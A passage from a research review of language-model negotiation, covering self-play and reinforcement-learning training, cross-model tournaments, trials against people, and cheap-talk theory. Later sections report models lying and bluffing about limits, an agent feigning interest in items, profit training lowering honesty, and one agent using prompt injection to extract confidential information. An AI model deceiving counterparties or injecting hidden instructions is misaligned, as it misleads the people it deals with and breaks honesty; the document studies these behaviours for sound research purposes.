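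Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the small models captured. The 8B model's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%. But most of the models also closed fewer deals. The 14B model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97% of feasible deals to 49%. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The 14B seller's deal rate rose to 99%, and the 8B buyer's share fell back to 20%. On most measures, the models finished within two percentage points of where they had started.

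The authors trace this to the reward. It includes the model's share of the surplus, but neither walking away nor accepting a deal below the model's own reservation value adds anything to that part. Refusing a loss-making deal therefore earns the model no more than accepting it, while closing a deal might always bring some reward. Where no good price existed, the 8B seller still made deals with o3-mini, an OpenAI model absent from training, in 4% of cases at first, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving over-budget deals a negative reward.

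This explanation fits the 14B seller well. Multiplying its share of the surplus by its deal rate gives a rough measure of what it earned from all feasible deals. This was about 38% before training, at most 39% after imitation, even if its share rose as much as any model's did, and about 40% after reinforcement learning. Holding out had gained the seller little or nothing, and the failed deals had cost the buyer money too. Training that maximises the seller's earnings would therefore tend to remove the habit.

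The 8B buyer is harder to explain. After imitation, it closed 70% of feasible deals and took a 41% share of the surplus in them, or about 28% of all the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, its share fell to 20%, so it would have earned less than before even if it had closed every deal. Training reduced the surplus this model captured, even though the reward was based on surplus. Bergemann and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study, with one training opponent and one algorithm, and reinforcement learning may simply have gone badly for this model.

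The first stage, imitation, seems to have taught the models some strategy. Before training, the small buyers did much worse when their budgets were low and the range of acceptable prices was narrow. In the fifth of cases with the lowest budgets, imitation raised the 8B buyer's share of the surplus against o3-mini from 1.8% to 31.5%. The gap between the lowest and highest budgets shrank from 15–25 percentage points to 7–9. Since this held against an unfamiliar opponent, the models had probably learned to scale their offers to the value of the item rather than memorising prices. A model can therefore learn bargaining skill from self-play transcripts, at least when a stronger model produced them.

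### When both copies keep learning

Liu et al. and Bergemann et al. both froze the opponent. In *Breaking the Impasse*, both sides are the same model and both keep learning. In its resource-trading game, the player whose holdings end up worth more wins. A win earns +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the game is zero-sum even though the trading resembles a mixed-motive game.

When the researchers trained a small Qwen3 model against copies of itself, its training reward rose and its conversations grew longer, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. The copies' wins and losses cancel out, so the rising reward reflected basics such as making valid moves.

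The cause was a lack of variety, because the copies soon settled into routines that produced the same result nearly every time. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the difference between a game's reward and the model's usual reward in that role. If the first player always wins, both rewards for that role are +1. The difference is then zero and the model stops changing, which an observer could mistake for mastery of the game.

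The researchers' remedy keeps two running averages of the reward, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. If the two converge while nearly all games end the same way, the method treats learning as stalled. It then lowers the credit for the usual result and raises it for rare ones, which pushes the model to try something else. In negotiation, the method raised the 4B model's average win rate against GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models to 32%, compared with 21% for the best existing self-play method and 1% without training.

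The improvement is narrower than those figures suggest. On a variant of the game with randomly drawn resource values, the win rate was 15%, hardly above the 14.5% of an older method. The 8B model did slightly worse than the 4B model on the original game and only slightly better on the variant.

### What self-play can still add

GPT-3.5 mainly learned from self-play how to finish a game with a valid deal, which current models can already do. The five frontier models that Bergemann and colleagues tested, most of them from 2025, closed between 86% and 98% of feasible deals. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) found even higher rates in a game about contracts with seven to ten terms. Playing as sellers without extra training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra closed 100% and 99.9% of deals, and Google's open Gemma 4 models with 12 and 31 billion parameters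 each closed 100%. Agreement is easy in this game because the seller does worse with no deal than with the worst possible contract, but with rates this high, training has almost no room to improve them.

Training can still improve the price and the other terms. Tabacof and Joglekar trained Gemma sellers with GRPO against two OpenAI models and tested them on Sonnet 5 and Terra. The 31B seller improved from 0.54 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the seller's worst contract and 1 is its best. With the standard training settings, 93% of that gain came out of the buyer's share, and the two sides' combined value barely changed. Tripling the learning rate, which makes each training step change the model more, gave the seller about the same gain but halved the buyer's loss. The combined value rose, which means the untrained models had been agreeing to contracts worth less in total than they could have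 been.

Part of the trained sellers' advantage may come from naming concrete terms in the first message. The 31B seller did this in almost every negotiation after training with the higher rate, compared with 26% of negotiations before. Language models tend to settle near the opening offer, so this change could explain much of the gain, but Tabacof and Joglekar did not test sellers with a fixed opening and cannot say how much it contributed.

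Training can also improve the choice of whom to bargain with. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one seller several buyers with hidden budgets and too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Untrained frontier models tended to pursue the highest bidder so far. A seller trained to maximize its profit learned to probe the other buyers first and earned more than the frontier models.

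None of these gains required an opponent that learns. The argument for self-play is that a frozen opponent has fixed weaknesses, which a model will learn to exploit with enough training. This happened when Tabacof and Joglekar raised the learning rate of their smallest seller, with 2.3 billion parameters, to ten times the standard rate. Its average score rose, but only because it did better against Terra, a relative of the OpenAI models it had trained against. It did no better against Sonnet 5. It also closed fewer deals, and in the negotiations that failed it refused to concede turn after turn. A copy that learned alongside the seller might have stopped giving in to that tactic, or the two might have settled into some new routine together, as the copies in *Breaking the Impasse* did.

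Knowing when to walk away is another skill that current training methods teach unevenly. Filtered behaviour cloning is badly suited to teaching it because a seller that correctly refuses a hopeless deal scores zero, and the filter discards that transcript whenever the average score is above zero. Giving bad deals a negative reward fixes this, whether or not the opponent learns.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest training against a variety of models, or against earlier versions of the model itself. This would keep some of the pressure of self-play but make it harder for two copies to develop a private code. It is still unclear whether, in bargaining over prices and contracts, a partner that learns adds anything beyond a good mix of frozen ones. Finding out would take two training runs that differ only in whether the partner learns, followed by a test of both models against unfamiliar opponents.

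## How well current models bargain with copies, rivals and people

Companies already let language models negotiate for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses such agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. How well agents bargain depends on whom they face and on whether one measures the value they create or the share they claim. Most of the evidence concerns unaided models, which have no negotiation training and no scaffold (prompts and code that add steps such as planning). Most of these models date from 2025.

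### Creating value with a copy

Zhu and colleagues measured value creation with a case called *SnyderMed*, in which a firm hires a consultant for a short job. The two sides must agree on a start date, a division, a city, a monthly salary, a signing bonus and a housing allowance, and they value these terms differently. For example, a signing bonus costs the firm slightly more than the same amount of salary, but the consultant has debts and, up to a limit, values a bonus well above salary.

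Each of 13 models played this case 20 times against a copy of itself, and 23 pairs of MBA students played it at the end of a negotiation course. The score is the pair's joint gain as a fraction of the largest possible joint gain. The students averaged 0.874, a joint gain of $62,515. GPT-5 averaged 0.960, Gemini 3 Pro 0.953 and Grok 4 0.943, all significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 0.800. On average, pairs of GPT-5 copies missed about $2,900 of the possible gain, student pairs about $9,000 and pairs of Opus copies about $14,300.

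Opus 4.5's results were also unusually steady, with a margin of error of 0.012 on its average, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for most of the others. Its copies consistently got about 80% of what was available, so they probably missed the same trades each time.

These averages leave out talks that failed. Gemini 3 Pro closed all 20 deals, GPT-5 closed 19 and Grok 4 closed 18. Counting failures as zero would put Gemini 3 Pro first with 0.95, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.91 and Grok 4 with 0.85. Zhu and colleagues also narrowed the field from 326 models to these 13 by screening out those that could not complete *SnyderMed* or that kept haggling when no deal was possible, because the seller insisted that a house stay residential and the buyer wanted to redevelop it.

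Some of the gap between models may come from how much they reason before each message. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues tested this in *The Price of Thought* (2025) by switching reasoning on and off. Copies of each model played three games in English, German and Italian. One was a version of *Deal or No Deal*. In another, each player saw only its own grid of letters, and the two had to move letters until their grids matched. In the third, both players were in a sinking balloon and had to agree which items to keep within a weight limit. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the percentage of games played within the rules with the quality of the results.

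| Model | All games and languages, reasoning off → on | *Deal or No Deal* in English, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 → 92.5 | 32.3 → 87.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 → 90.5 | 23.7 → 75.7 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 → 86.6 | 90.1 → 94.4 |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 → 75.0 | 22.5 → 57.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 → 15.1 | 43.5 → 24.3 |

Reasoning raised GPT-5's score by half and almost quadrupled its cost. GPT-5-mini scored within two points of GPT-5 at a much lower cost. Llama is the exception, but its "reasoning" version is a separate model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

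It is less clear that reasoning improved the bargaining itself. In this version of *Deal or No Deal*, one badly formatted message ends the game, so GPT-5's score of 32.3 without reasoning may reflect formatting errors as much as bad deals. Claude 4 scored 90.1 without reasoning, so the game can't require much reasoning. Reasoning probably helps most where there is a lot to calculate. Claude's big improvement came in the balloon game (26.2 to 83.8 in English), where players have to add up the weights and values of 15 or 35 items.

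The study also found that the open models reasoned almost entirely in English in the German and Italian games, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to check their reasoning. Claude 4 mostly reasoned in the language of the game.

### Claiming value from rivals

To measure claiming, Zhu and colleagues had the 13 models play each other in three cases. *Twisted Tree*, the emergency service quote for clearing storm debris, is about price alone. *Top Talent* is an executive hire with seven terms to negotiate. In *Z-lab*, an inventor licenses a health compound to a firm for an upfront payment plus a bonus that is due only if regulators approve the product. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, so both can gain from the bonus, which is in effect a bet on approval. If the inventor put the chance at 60% and the firm at 20%, a $10 million bonus would have an expected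 value of $6 million to the inventor and an expected cost of $2 million to the firm.

The researchers rank the models by the share of the available value they take, after correcting for role and who speaks first. The table lists some of these ranks beside the mirror-play scores.

| Unaided model | Joint value with its copy (*SnyderMed*) | Rank against rivals, multi-issue cases | Rank against rivals, price only | Average share, price only |
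|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 3 | 1 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 2 | 7 | 52.1% |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 6 | 3 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 8 | 4 | 51.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.902 | 11 | 10 | 45.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 4 | 2 | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 1 | 11 | 44.7% |

Opus 4.5 came eleventh of 13 when bargaining with its copy, first against rivals in the multi-issue cases and eleventh again on price. The confidence intervals of the leading models overlap, so its first place is uncertain, but it clearly did far better in the multi-issue cases than its score with its copy would suggest. One possible reason is that two copies of Opus miss the same trades, whereas a rival may propose them, and Opus then only has to get a good share of the result. Grok 3 mini showed the reverse pattern. It created more value with its copy than the students did with each other, but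 rivals took most of the pie when bargaining with it. The cases also differed, so some of the changes in rank may not be due to the opponents.

Ranking by share can also favour wasteful deals in multi-issue games. In the example pool from *Deal or No Deal*, player A scores 7 points in both the wasteful deal, where A gets the hats and the book, and the alternative, where A gets the hats and one ball. A's share of the total is 54% in the wasteful deal and 47% in the alternative, so a ranking by share favours the wasteful deal although A is no better off. This is close to scoring a mixed-motive game as if it were zero-sum, so the multi-issue ranks are best read together with the players' combined score.

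This problem disappears when agents bargain only over price, because every deal then creates the same surplus. GPT-5 took 63.1% of the surplus and closed 98.6% of its deals, so its large share did not come with many failed talks. GPT-5.2, a later model, took 51.0% and closed only 88.2%. The 13 shares average almost exactly 50%, so they must cover completed deals only. Multiplying share by deal rate gives GPT-5 about 62% of all the surplus on offer and GPT-5.2 about 45%, so a newer version of a model is evidently not always better at bargaining.

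Liang and Xu compared models with each other and with a theoretical standard, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers arrive. In the game they used, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations. The prompts explained the payoffs but gave no advice on how to play.

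The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium play. At the game's discount rates, this delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, which seems right, since an extra round between two programs may cost a real company very little.

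The strongest models wasted less and were also less likely to accept contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagships in none. A company using a cheap model would need a simple automatic check on profit, which would catch these errors.

However, more capable models did not reliably get a larger share. When copies played each other, the buyer took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Averaging over both roles would hide this difference. The 70% could mean that Qwen buys well or that it sells badly, and games between the companies' flagship models showed that it sells badly. As a seller against the other two, Qwen kept only 27% of the surplus, while Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer.

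Among models from one company, the stronger one tended to claim more. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, a much smaller difference than the gap between companies.

### Choosing a model is itself a game

Any ranking from cross-play depends on which models take part, so even a clear winner among five models might not win against a different five. In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of who comes out ahead, and why, in 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale did not name the models or the winner in the announcement, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

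Game theorists handle this with empirical meta-game analysis, which treats the choice of an agent as a move in a larger game. The analyst has every agent play every other agent and a copy of itself, and records the average payoffs. The analyst then finds an equilibrium population, a mix of agents in which no user could gain by switching agents. An agent's regret is how much less it earns against that population than the best available agent does. An agent with zero regret is a sensible choice when other users also choose sensibly.

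Suppose there are three agents, Tough, Fair and Soft, and each negotiation is over 10 points. The numbers below are invented and show each agent's average payoff, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Agent | Against Tough | Against Fair | Against Soft | Average against the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Fair | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Soft | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |

Tough wins the tournament easily, mostly by exploiting Soft. In mirror-play, Tough comes last with 1 point, and Fair and Soft tie at 5. If every user chose Tough because it won the tournament, the agents would mostly deadlock and earn 1 point each. A user who switched to Fair would then earn 3. Once everyone uses Fair, switching to either of the others lowers a user's payoff from 5 to 4, so nobody has a reason to change. Fair therefore has zero regret, and the others have a regret of 1.

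A tournament average gives every opponent equal weight, including weak ones that few people would deploy. Meta-game analysis instead weights opponents by how common they would be if users chose well. But its results can change when someone adds a new agent, and some sets of agents have several equilibrium populations, with different agents doing best in each. The analysis also assumes that users know the payoffs, which they may not.

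### Against people

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 against MBA students in two negotiation cases. In *Main Street*, a property sale, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in a balanced sample of 68 completed sales. That figure combines sessions with and without a scaffold, but GPT-5 took significantly more than the students even without the scaffold.

The students were always the sellers in this case and never played it against each other, so part of GPT-5's advantage could come from being the buyer. The role probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-5 played both roles equally often against other models in *Twisted Tree* and still got 63.1%.

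The other case was *Top Talent*, which the students played as a final assignment right after lessons on how to handle this kind of negotiation. GPT-5 had a scaffold throughout, so the result doesn't show how it would have done unaided. The students took 53.8% of the pie in 40 completed deals, a lead too small to be statistically significant. A sample this small could easily hide a real advantage of several points for either side. Still, the result shows that well-prepared students can compete with GPT-5 when it has a scaffold.

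People may also bargain by different rules from models. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program play the same trading games. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, so it works like money. Each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both can gain by trading blue for green. Players take turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and cannot talk.

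The program keeps a probability for each set of values the other players might have. It proposes the swap with the best expected gain, allowing for the chance that someone will accept, and rules out values that don't fit the replies. Groups of these programs achieved 74–80% of the best possible total gain. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45% across the versions.

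GPT-4o and the human players reached similar totals but traded very differently. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, which many of them described as fair. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies readily accepted. The program asked for more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused. It could do this because a refusal only lost it one turn. The same style would be riskier in a negotiation where the other side may walk away for good.

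Each type of player faced only its own type, so the language models' generosity did not reduce their group's total. Against people, it could lower the models' scores, since a person might notice it and start asking for more. People may also turn down a lopsided offer that another model would accept. A model's rank against other models and its score with a copy of itself are therefore unreliable guides to its results with people.

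GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024 and are now several generations old, so their exact scores are out of date. But at least one newer model still tends to concede. GPT-5-mini accepted most of the low offers it received in *SocialGym*.

### The model or the instructions?

Someone who sends an agent to bargain can choose its model and its instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared the effects of these two choices in a small market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded on Slack for a week without human involvement. In the one market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

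In two of the four versions of the market that Anthropic ran, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku was.

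The employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher initial asking prices. Buyers who did so did not pay less. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random while people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for an aggressive agent may have differed in other ways.

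Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a short chat about what each person liked to read. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions, but 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their owners liked less so that everybody would get one.

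This market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about what people wanted. When Anthropic compared each agent's ranking of the books with its owner's, the two agreed on 61% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Better bargaining would not fix this, because the agent would still be pursuing the wrong book.

Other evidence suggests that instructions matter more. In MIT's international negotiation competition, 286 people wrote prompts for agents that played 182,812 negotiations, and Liang and Xu cite the results as evidence that prompting strategy matters a great deal. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better outcomes. The contestants were writing prompts to win, which is different from mentioning a preferred style in a ten-minute interview. Some of the agents' tactics went well beyond style. 凤凰网 describes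 one agent that used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the other model in its messages to try to extract confidential information.

The finding on warmth seems to conflict with *PieArena*, where a better reputation went with a smaller share. The 13 models' reputation scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, and a lead of 0.1 over the opponent went with a share about 2.3 points lower. Both results could still be true, because taking a large share may itself damage a model's reputation, and warmth may help mainly by preventing talks from breaking down. *PieArena*'s shares leave out talks that break down.

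The largest effect of a prompt appears in Liang and Xu's experiments, where the prompts state how much value each side loses with every round of delay. Among the factors the experiment varied, these patience figures accounted for 90% of the variation in how the surplus was divided. Liang and Xu point out that a company could raise its profit by giving its agent a well-chosen figure that differs from the true one.

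That advice needs care because both agents in the experiment knew both figures, whereas an agent that merely acts patient has to convince an opponent who cannot see its prompt. This is Schelling's point about bargaining strength, and it may explain why the patience figures mattered so much more than an order to be aggressive. Any agent can adopt a tough tone, but the figures changed what each side knew about the other's position.

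## Lying, bluffing and what a listener can believe

Negotiators can make most claims about their limits and preferences without penalty, and the other side cannot check them. Economists call this cheap talk. When a buyer announces a top price of $16,000, the seller can't look up the buyer's budget, and the buyer can still pay more later. Whether the seller should believe the announcement depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

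### When cheap talk carries information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that can give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. The firm wants to match the job to her ability, which only she knows. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

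In a zero-sum game, talk cannot help either player if neither is fooled. The listener can do at least as well as in silence by ignoring every message. The speaker can too, by choosing messages at random, because the listener then learns nothing and one player's gain is the other's loss. Since neither player has to end up worse off and the payoffs add up to zero, neither ends up better off. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) states that every equilibrium of such a game has the same payoffs as "babbling", in which messages carry no information. Two competent players of *Deal or No Deal* at λ = −1 could therefore skip the conversation, though a gullible player could still lose by listening.

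*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when interests partly coincide, vague messages can be credible even if precise ones are not. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the listener's action and that side's ideal. The listener could not trust an exact report, because the speaker would always exaggerate. But the speaker can honestly say "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The listener then acts on the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 would like the listener to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. With a higher number it prefers "high". With a lower number it has no reason to exaggerate,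 because 0.65 is further from its ideal than 0.15.

The dividing line in this example is 0.5 minus twice the speaker's bias. At a bias of 0.25 or more, there is no dividing line, and the listener again learns nothing from talk. At a bias below about 0.083, the speaker can credibly use three messages instead of two.

Claims can also be easier to believe when there are several issues to discuss. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the buyer would learn nothing from praise for both goods. But the seller gains equally from either sale, so the buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, in the example pool from *Deal or No Deal*, player A has good reason to be truthful about wanting the hats more than the book.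 If A claimed to need at least eight points, that would be much less believable, because A would like B to believe it whether or not it was true.

Even haggling over a price leaves some room for honest signals, because both sides want a sale. Backus, Blake and Tadelis studied millions of online bargaining interactions in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (2019). They argue that some sellers use round asking prices to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. A seller who would rather wait for a better price has no reason to use a round number.

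People also seem to lie less than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk achieved more of the possible gains from trade than theory allows when both sides have private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

### Lies, bluffs and slips

Language models learned from human writing, so they might have picked up some of this honesty. Testing that requires separating several kinds of false or misleading message. A seller who invents a rival offer is lying about a fact, while one who claims an absolute minimum of $9,000 when the real minimum is $7,000 is bluffing about a limit. A model that offers four balls from a pool of three has probably miscounted. Some studies look at stated intentions instead. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts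 cases in which a model announces one choice and makes another.

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. In one of the games that Lewis and colleagues published, an agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It first asked for the hats and all four books, offering only the ball. When the human player refused, it conceded the books, which it didn't value, kept both hats and scored 10 to the person's 6. The researchers concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They found numerous cases of feigned interest but gave no rate. This agent also used search as well as self-play training, so self-play may not be the whole explanation. In this game, the tactic affected how the items were divided but didn't reduce the combined score, since each hat was worth more to the agent than to the person.

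Liao and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They had GPT-4 flag messages in which a player lied about an item's value, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had agreed. Over ten rounds of self-play training, the share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed-motive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative game. They took this as evidence that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict.

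A simpler explanation is that most of the flagged messages were probably accidental errors, which training removed along with the model's other mistakes. Players in the cooperative game have no reason to lie, yet the untrained model's messages were flagged almost as often there as in the mixed-motive game. The GPT-4 check also did not cover feigned interest. An agent that asks for books it doesn't want makes no false claim about their value, so the trained models could have used that tactic without raising the count.

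### Lie rates in business cases

Zhu and colleagues separated mistakes from lies more carefully in *PieArena*. They gave a language model judge the transcript and both sides' private instructions. The judge counted invented facts, false statements about the speaker's own limits or circumstances, and misstated rules. It ignored vague phrases such as "budget is tight" and arithmetic errors in a deal's value. The lie rate is the number of lies per message, so a message with two lies counts twice.

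The rate was higher in the price-only *Twisted Tree* than in the two multi-issue cases for 12 of the 13 unaided models. It rose from 6.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and from 23.3% to 50.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate fell from 47.9% to 24.0%.

Many of the lies in *Twisted Tree* are bluffs. In one game o4-mini-high, as a homeowner who could pay up to $17,000, called $9,500 "truly my max". Sonnet 4.5, as a contractor with a minimum of $7,000, described $8,875 as an "absolute bottom line". Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining invites such claims because the players have little to argue about except costs and limits that nobody can verify. The pattern also fits cheap-talk theory, since the players share fewer interests when they can't trade one issue against another. But it rests on one price case and two multi-issue cases, which also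 differ in other ways.

A lie can do more damage in a multi-issue negotiation than in one over price alone. A bluff about price moves money from one side to the other if they still reach a deal, but a false claim that an option is banned removes a choice that might have made both sides better off. Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter, told a candidate that the company's lawyers prohibited a job rotation, although its instructions allowed one after a legal review.

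Lies are still hard to tell from mistakes. In the same game, the candidate complained that a salary of $144,000 was $21,000 below the market midpoint, when the real gap was about $6,000. The judge called this a lie, but it could have been an arithmetic error.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share 3.2 percentage points larger. Even a gap as wide as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, about 0.41 lies per message, would correspond to only 1.3 points.

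The analysis does not establish that lying wins a larger share. It controls for which models were playing, but a model may bargain harder in some games than in others, and hard bargaining could produce both the lies and the larger share. The sample includes only completed deals that left both sides better off, so it omits any deal that a lie ruined. A larger share can also be a share of a smaller total. The analysis also leaves out price bargaining, where lies were most common. In *Twisted Tree*, two of the three models with the highest lie rates, Sonnet 4.5 and ERNIE 4.5, took the smallest shares of all 13. An experiment could settle this by giving the same agent the same offers with true messages in some games and false ones in others.

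### Knowing more and getting less

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closer to such an experiment by controlling what each side knows. A buyer and a seller haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. The seller's limit for the rice lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal is always possible. Sometimes both players know the other's exact limit, sometimes only one does and sometimes neither does. A player who doesn't know the exact limit knows only its range.

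Five models each played 80 games against copies of themselves in every condition. GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts on two scales from 0 to 4. The honesty scale ran from outright lies (0) through misleading but technically true claims (1) and withholding information (2) to full openness against the player's own interest (4). The credulity scale measured how readily the other player accepted claims it couldn't verify, with 2 as neutral.

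When only one player knew both limits, that player scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty. In a typical example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed players scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, so they were slightly too trusting. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments by honesty in nearly the same order but distinguished misleading from lying differently, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact scores.

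Related bargaining theory predicts that the player who knows more will capture most of the surplus. The table shows the opposite. Failed talks count as zero in the shares shown.

| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, buyer uninformed | Seller's share, both informed | Seller's share, seller uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
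| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

The opening offers explain much of this. An uninformed player opened with a demand beyond the other player's true limit in about two thirds of games, compared with 5–7% when both knew the limits. It didn't know that its demand was impossible, so its ignorance worked like one of Schelling's commitments. The informed player opened more softly and conceded more, as if it would accept any profitable deal. Holding out for another round or two carried little risk, so this softness is a weakness in the models' play.

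Misleading messages therefore did not help the better-informed player get a better price. When the researchers removed messages from GPT-5.2's games, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, so the informed seller did better without them. The uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed. However, these games were all between copies of the same model, and a scripted opponent that held firm might have shown that the uninformed players were too trusting.

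Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that an older 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became less honest when they used reinforcement learning to reward it for its own profit, even though they did not reward deception. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm, and lowered the score by up to 0.72. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

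Self-play training did no better. A model trained in both roles against itself became less honest as a seller, and copies of it closed fewer deals than untrained copies did. The total value of their deals fell by up to 14% of the surplus.

This seems to contradict Liao and colleagues' result, since both studies rewarded players for their own gains. A likely explanation is that their GPT-3.5 model could gain most by avoiding basic errors, whereas a model that can already close deals has to gain by getting a better price, and misleading the other side is one way to do that. The studies used different games and measures, so this is only a plausible explanation.

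### When the other side remembers

None of these games gave a liar's partner a chance to retaliate later. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. The reputation score in *PieArena* comes from a judge that reads a single transcript and rates the speaker's suitability for repeat business. The judge does not see the private instructions, so a convincing lie does not necessarily lower the score. Of the 13 unaided models, GPT-5.2 had the best reputation score and a lie rate of 33.9%. Grok 3 mini had the lowest lie rate, at 5.8%, and the worst reputation score.

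Real partners sometimes find out that they were bluffed. Suppose a bluff earns a seller an extra $300, but a buyer who discovers it will go elsewhere, costing the seller $1,000 in future business. The bluff pays only if the chance of discovery is below 30%. That may be true of a one-off sale to a stranger, but probably not of a supply contract renewed every year. Researchers have begun to study these longer relationships. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) examines trust in repeated group talks, and *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines penalties to a marketplace agent's reputation.

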